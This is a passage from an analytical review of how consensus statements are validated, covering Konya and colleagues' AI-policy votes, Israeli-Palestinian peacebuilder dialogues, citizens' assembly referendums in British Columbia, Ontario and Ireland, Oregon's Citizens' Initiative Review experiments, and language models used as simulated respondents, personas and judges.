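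The setting made more difference. An almost identical ranking won 73% in the vaccine policy, nine points more than in the medical one. Different people voted in each case, but sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points. The vaccine version may have been more convincing because it explained that the guidelines at the top of the ranking were written by medical experts who had reviewed all the research.

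The opening clauses show a similar pattern. They said only that the policy should change as AI develops and new issues arise, which commits an assistant to nothing. This clause got 92% in the policy on wars and 88% in the one on vaccines, but 74% in the medical one, where the policy was called a "dynamic framework". So vague statements can be very popular, but people may still dislike how one is worded.

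### How much weight the result can bear

The sample was unusually enthusiastic about AI. Only 26% of respondents were more concerned than excited about it, against 52% of Americans in the Pew survey that the researchers used for comparison. The medical policy had the support of 54% of this group, 78% of those who were equally excited and concerned, and 87% of those who were more excited. If we make a rough correction by weighting the three groups by their shares in the Pew survey, support falls from 75% to about 66%. The researchers' warning that true support might be up to 10% lower therefore seems to refer to percentage points.

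This correction assumes that attitudes to AI are the only relevant difference between the sample and the public. But the sample differed in other ways too. For example, Hispanic Americans made up 7% of it, compared with 19% of the public. Still, the policy would keep a clear majority after the correction, and it had a narrow majority even among people who were more concerned than excited about AI.

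The researchers do not mention excluding earlier participants from the final vote, but this is a smaller worry. Even if 50 of the 1,000 final voters had taken part before, and their support was 20 points higher than everyone else's, the result would be only one point too high.

The material voters read beforehand matters more, and it is why Konya and colleagues describe their result as the public's informed support. The explanation of how the policy was made may itself have raised support, because people may favour a policy they believe ordinary citizens and experts wrote together. At the end of the session, 82% of the final voters said they would trust the process. Telling only half of the voters where the text came from would have shown how much this knowledge affected support.

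Konya and colleagues take the rise in support after the clause votes as basic evidence that the dialogue changed people's views, though a wish to be consistent could also explain it. It would have helped to take respondents through a second policy in the same way, because the explanation and the clause votes would then have affected both results, and the difference between the results would mostly reflect the policies' texts.

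The researchers could have asked people to rate three versions they already had, which were GPT-4's first draft, the version with the experts' changes and the final one. This would have shown what each step added. The first draft might have scored just as well. The later steps would then have been worthwhile only if they improved quality, which the vote was not designed to measure.

Konya and colleagues had no objective measure of quality, but they asked GPT-4 to compare each clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It classed none of the comparisons as conflicts, between 13% and 27% as consistent, and the rest as neutral. This check might catch a clause that calls for discrimination, but it would easily pass one that has little content or gives bad medical advice. Konya and colleagues also suggest asking several people to apply a policy to the same cases and checking whether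 they interpret it the same way. That test would be more useful, because people who support the same clause may understand it differently.

### When only the participants vote

In 2024, during the war in Gaza, two of the same researchers and several new colleagues used a similar process with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They ran the project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people from the three groups then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

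To find common ground, the researchers looked for answers with high lowest-group support. They worried that this would exclude an answer that both nations accepted if the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one age group or religious group would reject it. They therefore also used the method behind Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds context to posts. It models the vote of person p on statement s as

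μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s.

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, and i_p is how readily this person agrees with anything. The f terms place the person and the statement along the main line of division, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The term i_s is the statement's appeal to people regardless of side. The researchers looked for statements with a high i_s and an f_s close to zero.

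A language model combined the selected answers into short statements, and representatives of all sides reviewed them. The participants then rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. For all ten published statements, at least 84% of participants on every side agreed or strongly agreed. Five were demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement, and participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first among them.

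Unlike the 75–81% for the AI policies, these percentages come from the people whose answers supplied the statements, so the higher figures do not show that the peacebuilders' process was better at finding common ground. Participants in the joint dialogue were volunteers who already worked for peace, and many had taken part in an earlier round. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues say that the results do not represent the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations, who may hold more entrenched views.

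Whether this is a weakness depends on what the statements are for. The network turned the demands to world leaders into a letter from "a united body of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders". That description covers only the peacebuilders, so their vote is the right way to check it. The other five statements were messages to residents of the region. It would be useful to know how residents react to them, but the published figures don't measure this.

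The researchers also asked participants to rank the statements, and the rankings reveal something that the agreement figures hide. A first place was worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on, and each side's average counted equally. These are the results for the messages to residents:

| Message to residents | Lowest agreement on any side | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
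| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 0.49 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 |
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 0.43 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

The call to end occupation and settlement expansion had the least agreement, but participants gave it almost as high a priority as the leading message. The proposed coalition had 92% agreement, yet participants gave it by far the lowest priority. If the organisers had kept only the messages with at least 90% agreement on every side, they would have dropped the call, which many participants considered important, and kept the coalition, which few did.

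Konya, Thorburn and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may favour bland or abstract statements, and they want to develop automatic measures of how concrete a statement is. They also propose testing future statements on a representative sample. No representative online panels exist for places such as the West Bank and Gaza, so they suggest telephone and face-to-face interviews, including in rural communities and refugee camps.

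## Citizens' assembly recommendations put to voters and survey samples

Some governments have gone further than a sample survey and put a mini-public's recommendation to the whole electorate. A referendum is the largest form of the test, with huge numbers of people who took no part in the deliberation voting in secret. Their votes, unlike survey answers, have consequences. But by polling day they have been through a campaign, and the text they vote on may not be the one the mini-public recommended.

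| Referendum | Support in the mini-public | Support among voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, electoral reform, 2005 | 95% | 57.7% | 38 |
| British Columbia, same proposal, 2009 | 95% | 39.1% | 56 |
| Ontario, electoral reform, 2007 | 92% | 36.9% | 55 |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% | 62% | 17 |
| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Ireland, family, 2024 | no vote on this wording | 32.3% | |
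| Ireland, care, 2024 | no vote on this wording | 26.1% | |

### Electoral reform in Canada

British Columbia's assembly spent most of 2004 considering how the province should elect its legislature. Members studied voting systems, held fifty public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. They recommended a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters number the candidates in order of preference. When it announced its final report, the BC Citizens' Assembly (2004) promised that the system would bring fairer results, more choice for voters and weaker party discipline.

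The 95% comes from the last of three votes. Members first preferred this system to a mixed one by 123 to 31, so a fifth of those voting favoured a different reform. The next day they preferred it to the existing system by 142 to 11, and then agreed by 146 to 7 to recommend it. The final vote recorded what members could accept as the assembly's position, which is easier to agree on than which system they liked best.

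Ontario's figure has the same weakness. Santucci (2007) reports in *Ontario will vote on MMP* that the assembly voted 94 to 8 to send a mixed system to the voters. Under this system, voters still elect local members, but parties receive extra seats to bring their totals closer to their share of the vote. In the previous vote, 16 of the 103 members had preferred the existing system, so at least eight people wanted no change but were willing to let the public decide. If we count only members who preferred the new system, support in the assembly was at most 84%, and the gap falls from 55 points to about 48.

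The gap is still very large. Members may have favoured reform from the start, since people content with the electoral system had less reason to accept an invitation to examine it. They had also spent months on a subject that most voters had hardly considered. In Ontario, all the parties avoided making the referendum a major campaign issue, and the two largest stood to lose power under a proportional system.

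British Columbia required 60% of the vote for the change to pass, as Ratner notes in *The BC Citizens' Assembly*. Ontario set the same threshold and, according to Santucci, also required a majority in at least 64 of its 103 districts. A clear majority of voters endorsed British Columbia's 2005 proposal, but it fell short of 60%. When the province voted on it again four years later, support was almost 19 points lower.

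The assembly's recommendation had not changed in those four years, so something else must have caused the drop. In 2005 people voted on whether to change to the new system, while in 2009 they chose between the new system and the existing one. The second vote also had official Yes and No campaigns, whose leaders the government had selected. Voters may have learned more about the proposal or heard more against it. The same recommendation won a majority in the province in 2005 but not in 2009, and a poll's margin of error does not account for that difference.

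All three Canadian ballot papers named the assembly as the source of the proposal, so voters could choose to follow its judgment. In 2007 and 2009, most voted against the proposal.

### Ireland before 2024

Ireland's best-known assembly recommendations fared better with voters. The Convention on the Constitution, a third of whose members were politicians, backed same-sex marriage with 79% of the vote in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it two years later. On abortion, the results were 64% in the assembly and 66% in the referendum, which Glennon (2024) calls "a striking correlation" in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*.

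The match is less striking when we compare the questions. The 64% were assembly members who favoured abortion without restriction. The public voted on a constitutional amendment that would allow such a law, and the government had promised to legalise access within a time limit. A voter who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape could reasonably have voted Yes, but would not have belonged to the assembly's 64%.

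Glennon credits the result to an existing public consensus and an assembly that worked out a concrete proposal. If she is right about the consensus, the referendum is good evidence that the assembly's members thought much as the public did. It is weaker evidence about what their deliberation added, because voters might have approved a similar amendment without the deliberation.

### How far the 2024 wording departed from the recommendation

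The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality made 45 recommendations, two of which led to referendums on 8 March 2024. One concerned Article 41.2 of the constitution, which refers to a woman's "life within the home" and says that the state shall "endeavour to ensure" that economic necessity does not force mothers to work at the expense of their duties there. The assembly wanted to replace it. A parliamentary committee then proposed wording close to the assembly's recommendation, but the government wrote its own:

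| | Assembly | Parliamentary committee | Government's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care covered | In the home and the wider community | Within and outside the home and family | Given by family members to one another |
| The state's duty | Take "reasonable measures" to support it | Take "reasonable measures" to support it | "Strive to support" it |

The government therefore changed both parts of the recommendation. It left out care outside the family, and it replaced an obligation to act with an obligation to try. The proposed text used "strive", which means nearly the same as "endeavour" in the article it was meant to replace. The campaign group Global Women's Strike reprints the two texts side by side.

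The Irish Times (2024) reported that Leo Varadkar, then the head of government, was unsure the assembly's wording was stronger than the government's. He had some grounds for doubt. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a site on constitutional law, Irish courts have always been very reluctant to make the state take positive action on constitutional rights. A firmer verb might therefore have achieved little in court. But his doubt concerned only the strength of the duty. The assembly's recommendation also covered neighbours and paid carers, whom the government's amendment left out.

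The family amendment was closer to what the assembly had proposed. According to the Green European Journal, the assembly had recommended protecting families not based on marriage. The amendment extended protection to families founded on "other durable relationships" but did not define the term. Glennon points out that the government presented no detailed plan for what either amendment would mean in law and policy.

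According to Bürgerrat's *“No” in referendums on gender equality*, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4%. The care vote does not show how the public would have received the assembly's proposal, because nobody voted on that proposal. The family vote was a closer test of the assembly's recommendation, and that amendment also failed, so rewording cannot fully explain the defeats.

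### Who answered the exit survey

The Electoral Commission's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) gives some idea of what voters objected to. Interviewers questioned 3,557 people as they left 185 polling stations. Among those who voted No on care, 25% gave lack of clarity or information as a reason. Among those who voted No on family, the most common reason was dissatisfaction with the wording. 31% of No voters in either referendum rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 45% of those who voted Yes on family and 49% of those who voted Yes on care.

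These answers suggest that the amendments lost some votes because their wording was vague. The assembly's wording might not have done better, though, since a firmer duty on the state could have won over some carers but worried some taxpayers. The government could have tested this beforehand by showing each version to a random half of a survey sample.

The survey also shows that testing a statement on fresh respondents can overstate its support. It found 41% support for the family amendment, compared with about 32% in the actual vote, and 32% support for the care amendment, compared with 26%. With this many interviews, sampling error alone would be roughly ±1.6 points, or somewhat more because the interviews were clustered at particular polling stations. The Electoral Commission concludes that No voters were probably more likely to refuse an interview. To produce the gap on the family question,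 a Yes voter must have been about one and a half times as likely as a No voter to take part.

The same could happen with a refined statement. If people who dislike it, or dislike the institutions behind it, are less willing to answer surveys about it, the surveys will overstate endorsement, and weighting may not correct the error. The pollsters weighted the Irish survey by region, time of day and size of polling station, but this barely changed the findings, and the survey's demographic profile was already as expected. Democracy International recalls that most predictions, including an *Irish Times* survey a week before the vote, had also wrongly pointed to a Yes.

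### What else a referendum measures

Turnout creates a similar problem for the referendum. Only 44.4% of registered voters took part and 32.3% of those voted Yes to the family amendment, which is about 14% of the register. Support in the electorate would have been 14% if every non-voter had opposed the amendment and about 70% if every non-voter had favoured it. Neither extreme is plausible, but because the result counts only people who cared enough to vote, it is an imperfect estimate of what the population thinks, even though it is the right basis for a political decision.

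Campaigns may be too short for voters to understand a text, or may lead them to distrust it. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil-society organisations, published an account criticising the Irish government for allowing itself only six weeks to explain the amendments and persuade people. Respondents in a survey experiment have even less time, but they read the text without hearing from its opponents.

Party loyalty may matter too. In the Irish exit survey, 61% of likely voters for the Greens, who were in government, said Yes to both amendments and 24% said No to both. But 53% of likely voters for Fianna Fáil, which was also in government, said No to both. So did 67% of likely voters for Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, although it had also supported a Yes vote. Some of these voters may have been judging the government, and others may have disliked the amendments for reasons that also explain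 their choice of party. The survey cannot separate the two.

Most people (83%) also voted the same way on both amendments. Another 12% voted Yes on family and No on care, the amendment the government had changed more, while 3% did the reverse. This small difference is hard to attribute to the rewording, because the care amendment was also the only one that removed the constitution's reference to women in the home.

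### What voters learned from Oregon's citizen panels

Studies of the Citizens' Initiative Review (CIR), which Oregon established in 2009, give researchers better control over who reads what. Before an election, a panel of 20 to 24 registered voters spends four or five days on one ballot measure, questioning its supporters, its opponents and independent experts. The panel then writes a single page with its main factual findings and the strongest arguments on each side. The state prints this page in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

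Unlike the refined statements in the rest of this subject, a CIR statement mainly informs people about a proposal that somebody else wrote. Researchers therefore test what readers know about the ballot measure and ask how they intend to vote on it, rather than whether they endorse the statement. The results for knowledge and voting intention often diverge.

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest analysis of effects on voters' knowledge. It pools experiments on thirteen panels in five states, with 10,872 voters. Each experiment randomly assigned voters to read the CIR statement or not, then asked them to judge claims about the ballot measure as true or false. On average, readers knew more about every measure except one. The article is inconsistent about the size of the gain. One sentence says correct answers rose from 44%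 to about 60%, while another says they rose by about 10 points. The smaller figure fits the 23% relative increase it also reports.

People who read the statement answered correctly 50% of the time, compared with 44% for those who read only the official guide. Of 69 factual claims with enough respondents to analyse, readers of the statement did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three, though the three negative results were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

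Readers of different backgrounds learned slightly different amounts. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, reanalysed the same thirteen experiments. The share giving confident, correct answers was about 10 points higher among white readers than white non-readers, and 7 points higher among Hispanic readers than Hispanic non-readers. Sex, age, education and interest in politics made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that members of minorities may doubt whether a mostly white panel heard their concerns, but they had no data to test this. A gap this small would matter little for a vote, but it means that explanatory material can affect groups unequally, which organisers should remember when they compare endorsement between groups.

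### How the statements changed votes

The first panels met in 2010. According to the *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens’ Initiative Review*, voters who read the statements became much less supportive of both measures reviewed. The evaluation also found that most of the electorate did not know the panels existed. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018) tested one of these statements in an online experiment and found that it changed readers' voting intentions, their knowledge and how they weighed competing values. A telephone survey gave more mixed results.

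In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) surveyed voters on three ballot measures just before the 2018 election, recording both voting intention and knowledge for the same people. (Már is the Ársælsson of the later articles.) Some voters read only the official pamphlet. Others read the CIR statement, with the pamphlet in Oregon and Massachusetts and without it in California. In the table, voting intention runs from −1 (everyone would vote No) to 1 (everyone would vote Yes), and the knowledge score averages zero in each state.

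| Measure | Panel's own vote | Voting intention: pamphlet only, then with statement | Knowledge: pamphlet only, then with statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing bond, Portland area | 12–8 against | 0.27, −0.13 | 0.03, −0.09 |
| Hospital staffing, Massachusetts | 10–7 against | −0.23, −0.21 | −0.17, 0.19 |
| Rent control, California | 12–8 in favour | −0.13, −0.01 | −0.05, 0.02 |

In the Portland area, support for the housing bond was 54% among people who read the pamphlet and 36% among those who also read the statement. These groups had only 70 and 67 members, so the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about ±16 points. In California, 28% supported rent control and 40% opposed it without the statement, compared with 33% and 34% with it. Már and Gastil's p-value of 0.053 for this shift comes from a test for change in one direction only. Testing for change in either direction would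 roughly double it.

Readers showed a clear gain in knowledge only in Massachusetts, where votes did not change. They scored no better on the facts in the places where votes changed, so learning the facts in the quiz cannot explain much of that change. The statement's arguments might explain it, since a quiz on facts would not measure their effect. Readers might also have been following the panel.

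### Testing whether people defer to the panel

A reader can endorse a text because she finds its content convincing or out of deference to whoever produced it. A voter who has no time to study rent control might sensibly conclude that a panel of ordinary people who spent four days on it knows better than she does. The political scientists Warren and Gastil call such a panel a "trusted information proxy".

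Már and Gastil looked for deference in two ways. In California, they varied how they described the panel to 554 readers of its statement. A random half read that the panel's members were "randomly selected", and the other half only that they were "chosen". They also randomly varied whether the description mentioned four days of discussion, independent experts, and advocates from both sides. If readers defer to a good process, these details should increase the statement's influence.

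None of them did so detectably. The details about selection, duration and experts did not raise trust in mini-publics either, and the estimates rule out gains of more than about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Mentioning the advocates lowered trust by 4 points, but that may be chance, because with four details tested, the probability of at least one such result by chance alone is nearly one in five. Other experiments have also found that people care less about random selection than theorists expected. Már and Gastil cite studies in the United States and Northern Ireland where it had no advantage over self-selection, and one in Finland where respondents did favour it. Another study they cite suggests that people care more about whether the mini-public shares their views. If so, people who defer to a mini-public do so mostly because they agree with it.

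The second approach compared people who trusted mini-publics with people who did not. Only 25% would trust a mini-public to make decisions for the wider public, while 39% would not and the rest were unsure. If deference explained the changes in votes, the statement should have changed the trusting group's votes more. Már and Gastil found no such difference, but they had few respondents for this comparison, and their estimates do not rule out a substantial difference. With seven times as many people, Gastil and colleagues did find that readers with more faith in citizens' discussions learned somewhat more, though they used a different measure of trust.

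Readers also had little to defer to. Már and Gastil note that voters did not see how the panellists had voted and could only infer it from which findings the statement put first. The experiments therefore show that a statement can change votes without giving the panel's verdict, but not what would happen if it began by saying that 12 of 20 citizens opposed the measure.

Other experiments come closer to this by telling some respondents what a mini-public concluded. Boulianne published such a study in 2018, as did Ingham and Levin. *Effects of Deliberative Minipublics on Public Opinion*, by Ingham and Levin, is about Social Security reform. Már and Gastil describe the evidence from these and similar studies as mixed, and note that respondents typically get a brief description of the mini-public's design before its findings. Respondents who then change their minds may have found the findings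 persuasive or may have trusted the people behind them. Comparing them with respondents who saw neither the description nor the findings does not show which.

Some newer work addresses a different question. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, examines how giving mini-publics an established role in policymaking affects political attitudes. People may see a decision as more legitimate because a mini-public was involved but still disagree with it, so a gain in legitimacy should not be reported as endorsement.

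### Blind and labelled ratings

To separate agreement with the content from deference to its source, researchers need to vary the text and the source independently. Suppose they randomly divide respondents into four groups and ask everyone whether they agree with a policy. The percentages are invented.

| What respondents see | Source not named | "A citizens' assembly recommended this" |
|---|---|---|
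| The policy in one line | 50% | 56% |
| The assembly's full statement | 60% | 63% |

The statement's content raises agreement by 10 points when people don't know where it came from. The assembly's name raises agreement by 6 points when people have little other information, but by only 3 when they can read the reasons. An experiment with only the top-left and bottom-right groups would show a 13-point effect, but not how much of it came from the content and how much from the name.

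A blind rating, in which respondents do not know the source, measures their response to the content. That response still includes palatability, since a vague or well-written text can please people whoever wrote it. A labelled rating measures the response to the content and the source together. The effect of the label is

D = A_labelled − A_blind,

where both figures come from randomly assigned groups who read the same text and answer the same question. D is positive if people defer to the source and negative if they distrust it. It can also be close to zero because the two reactions cancel out. In Már and Gastil's surveys, Republicans trusted mini-publics less than Democrats did, so researchers should estimate D separately for each party as well as overall.

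Researchers need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 5 percentage points when support is around 50%. Már and Gastil had about 277 on each side of their comparisons in California, enough to detect only much larger effects on votes.

This affects how to read several results from earlier sections. The 75–81% support for the AI policies that Konya and colleagues developed on Remesh came from voters who had read how the public and experts produced the text. Stray and colleagues hid which model had written each response, so knowing the model could not have influenced their approval scores. The two kinds of figure should not be compared directly. A label naming an AI system as the author might also affect support quite differently from one naming an assembly.

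Organisers need a blind rating to learn whether an assembly's reasons persuade people who did not hear the experts. If the text will appear in public under the assembly's name, a labelled rating better predicts how it will be received. Running both requires only a larger sample.

A blind rating removes deference to the panel, but that deference may be reasonable. A reader may accept a panel's finding about what a measure would cost, because the panel questioned experts and she did not, and then vote against its recommendation because she weighs the cost differently. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens to defer on the policy itself. To distinguish deference on facts from deference on policy, a survey would have to ask separately whether respondents believe the panel's factual findings and whether they support its recommendations, and name the source for only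 half of them.

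## Simulated respondents in place of fresh ones

Builders of consensus tools now often use a language model, instead of people, to predict whether a statement would win approval, mainly because they have so many texts to compare. In *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote 100 candidate fact-checking notes for each of 100 social media posts. Getting ten human ratings of every note would require 100,000 ratings. The study's human participants earned $15 an hour and each rated 24 notes in about 25 minutes, so at that pace the ratings would cost about $27,000 in pay alone. Collecting them would also take days, and a fact-check is of little use once a post has stopped spreading.

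Models replace respondents in three ways. A model can use a person's opinions to predict how she would rate a text she hasn't seen. It can play invented people, called personas, and vote as them. Or it can compare two texts and judge which one represents a person better. Predictions about real people are the easiest to check, because someone can ask those people.

### Predicting a known person's rating

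To test the predictions behind their slate on abortion, Fish and colleagues hid each participant's ratings of the five example statements one at a time. They gave GPT-4o the participant's written answers, the other four ratings with the reasons for them, and the statement whose rating was hidden. GPT-4o gave a probability for each of the seven rating levels, and the researchers used the probability-weighted average as the predicted rating.

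The predictions were off by 0.93 levels on average. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, so the model was picking up differences between people, not just which statements are popular.

Ordering statements is often harder for a consensus tool, because the candidates for a final text may be near-copies, whereas the example statements took distinct positions on abortion. Most of the ordering errors involved ratings only one level apart.

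Fish and colleagues also used the predictions to compare statements that GPT-4o wrote for groups of four with the statements the four members had written themselves. They scored each statement by the predicted rating of its least satisfied reader. A single generated statement beat all four members' statements 61.1% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote four and the researchers kept the one with the best predicted score, the figure rose to 79.0%. The researchers used the same predictions to choose the statement and to score it, so part of this rise may be selection inflation.

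Training on real preferences can matter more than a model's size. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, people's opinions and asked it to rank candidate group statements as those people would. It predicted their real rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the Habermas Machine's trained predictor, which has only 1.4 billion parameters. Current models might do better, but a builder would have to test them against real rankings too.

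### Personas that vote

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, used personas to study how voting rules choose among statements. They started from 815 detailed descriptions of invented American adults. For each of six topics, the model gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each of 100 personas, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. They gave each voting rule a random sample of 20 personas and 20 statements, and the task was to pick a statement that would serve as common ground for all 100 personas.

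The researchers define common ground by what groups can block. Voters who make up 30% of the population can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In general, a group T out of n voters blocks a statement if the share of alternatives that all its members prefer is greater than

1 − |T|/n + ε.

The score is the smallest ε at which no group can block the statement, so 0 is best. If 60% of voters all prefer the same 68% of alternatives, for example, the score is at least 0.28. These are the average scores for abortion:

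| How the statement was chosen | All personas | Conservative personas only |
|---|---|---|
| A voting rule based on vetoes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A language model wrote it, knowing only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| A language model wrote it, knowing 20 voters' descriptions | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| At random from the 100 statements | 0.061 | 0.175 |

With personas from across the political spectrum, a statement written without any information about the voters did about as well as the one chosen by the Schulze method, the rule used in the Habermas Machine (0.011). With conservative personas, it did worse than a random statement. Chooi and colleagues had expected models to struggle with a conservative electorate because their training aligns them with the general population.

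However, the votes also came from a language model. The good result for all personas might mean that models can identify what Americans can agree on, or only that models rate one another's writing highly. The conservative personas did not approve of everything a model wrote, which counts against the simplest form of the second explanation. This does not show whether real conservatives would have ranked the statements the same way.

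The personas are better suited to the study's main purpose, comparing voting rules. The comparison required 100 voters to rank 100 statements sixty times, which few people would agree to do. The researchers also ran the rules on real preference data and found the same order among the standard ones. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, did best, and a simple count of first choices did worst.

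Personas can also be too agreeable to be informative. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) based 3,200 personas on Canadians who had taken part in an international survey of adult skills. The personas, again played by a version of GPT-5-mini, rated 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy on six-point scales. For support, 99.5% of ratings were in the upper half of the scale, so an organiser could not use such a test to choose between policies. Ratings varied more on the other questions, with 56.4% in the upper half for personal benefit and 35.9% for effectiveness. Das and colleagues say their results are not estimates of Canadian public opinion.

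### Simulated groups that deliberate

Some researchers go further and let simulated people discuss an issue before they answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* compares such discussions with real ones. The human groups had worked on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. For each of 100 groups, the researchers created one agent per member, gave it that member's pre-discussion answer, and let the agents talk.

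Of the 45 human groups in which every member had posted a message, 51.1% ended in full agreement. For simulated versions of the same groups, the figure was 85.2% with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The gaps of 34 and 44 points each have a margin of error of about ±15 points, but both are clearly above zero.

Agreement was also a poor sign of a correct answer. When the cards showed words instead of letters and numbers, so that the model could not rely on the well-known solution, the agents in reasoning mode reached full agreement in 98.7% of groups. In 74.0% of all groups, they agreed on a wrong answer.

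Another experiment hid the agents' messages from one another. In the original puzzle, agents in the reasoning mode still gave identical answers in 91% of groups. They were copies of one model, so they could reach the same answer separately. A hundred simulated respondents may therefore provide much less information than a hundred people. In the chat mode, agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement in that mode depended on the agents reading each other's messages.

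Solving a logic puzzle is very different from deciding whether to endorse a policy. The study also includes a small trial, with 20 people in five groups, on a question with no correct answer: the ethics of AI in hiring. In that trial, the agents converged less than the people did. If the direction of the error depends on the task, organisers cannot correct simulated agreement by subtracting a fixed number of points.

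*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests a case closer to a real mini-public. It builds agents from a deliberative poll held in South Korea in 2017 and compares them with the real panel's survey answers at each stage. It finds that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions, and changing position in response to other participants are separate properties, so a transcript with plausible arguments on both sides is no evidence that the final vote is realistic.

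### Models as judges

On the Habermolt platform, AI agents interview their users and then deliberate on their behalf. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. *Habermolt* compares this procedure with nine other ways of writing one statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations.

To measure representativeness, a judge model read a user's profile and opinion, then chose between the statement under test and one that a model had written in a single step from a standard prompt. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the comparison counted only if it chose the same statement both times. For actionability, judges used a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Two judge models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored everything separately:

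| Method | More representative than the standard statement (GPT / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One step, with a prompt to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One step, with the standard prompt | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |

*Habermolt* concludes that representativeness and actionability trade off, and that the agents do not recognise a specific statement as theirs. The GPT judge's scores support this, but the Claude judge rated the specific statement more representative than the standard one 87% of the time, six points behind the agents' own procedure. By that judge's scores, organisers could make a statement much more specific with little loss of representativeness. Averaging the two judges' scores hides this disagreement, which only the users could settle.

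The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Before the researchers defined each level of the actionability scale, the Claude judge gave 95% of statements a 2.

### When the same kind of model writes, votes and judges

In this evaluation, models wrote the opinions, the statements and the rankings, and then judged the results. Users contributed mainly what they had told their agents, and only 8 of the 91 whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents submitted on their own initiative began with the same phrase. If a model writes both the opinions and the statement in its usual style, a judge may find that they match whether or not the users agree.

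Suppose a model estimates a statement's support as

m = a + b,

where a is the true support and b is the model's error for that statement. Simulating more respondents reduces random variation but does not change b, so some selection inflation remains however many the organisers simulate.

For example, if 100 candidate statements all have true support of 60%, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring statement will appear to have about 72.5% support. Fresh human respondents would put its support at 60% on average, but new personas played by the same model would give about 72.5% again.

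A different judge model helps to the extent that it makes different errors. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second model would put the winner at 67.5%, so more than half of the overestimate would remain. *Habermolt* first used only the GPT judge and found that the results shifted considerably depending on whether a GPT or a Gemini model had written each text. It then used Gemini to generate all the new statements and judges from other companies to evaluate them. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for a preference for whichever text comes first or second, but not for a preference for a certain style.

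Ratings from a small sample can also correct the predicted level of support. Suppose a model predicts 80% support among 1,000 people whose views it has been given, and organisers then ask a random 100 of them. The model had predicted 78% for these 100, but only 66% say yes. Subtracting the 12-point error from the 80% prediction gives an estimate of 68% for the whole group.

The model adds more when it is more accurate for individuals. If it was wrong about 30 of the 100 people, the margin of error is about ±10 points, no better than the ±9 points from the 100 human answers alone. If it was wrong about only 14, the margin falls to about ±7.

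### A simulated panel checked by people

In *Supernotes*, people rated texts that simulated raters had chosen. The paper builds on Community Notes, which shows a note under a post on X only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. For 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note meets this standard. De and colleagues tried to merge the proposed notes on a post into one that would meet it.

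For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes based on the existing ones. The system removed any that were longer than 280 characters, contained opinions or biased language, or added links missing from the original notes. A separate model, trained on 2.1 million real Community Notes ratings, then predicted how a random sample of the platform's raters would rate each candidate. The Community Notes algorithm combined the predicted ratings into a score, and the highest-scoring candidate became the "Supernote". On older posts, this simulated jury had identified the note that real raters liked best 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would.

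The researchers then recruited 42 American adults, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, from a paid-survey site. Each participant compared the Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts, without knowing which was which. Participants found the Supernote more helpful 75.2% of the time (95% interval 71% to 79%).

The jury imitated Community Notes users, and the 42 raters had neither supplied its ratings nor helped to choose the notes. But they were paid survey-takers, whereas Community Notes users are volunteers who check posts. The result therefore shows that the jury's choices appealed to outsiders, but it is weaker evidence of how Community Notes users would rate them.

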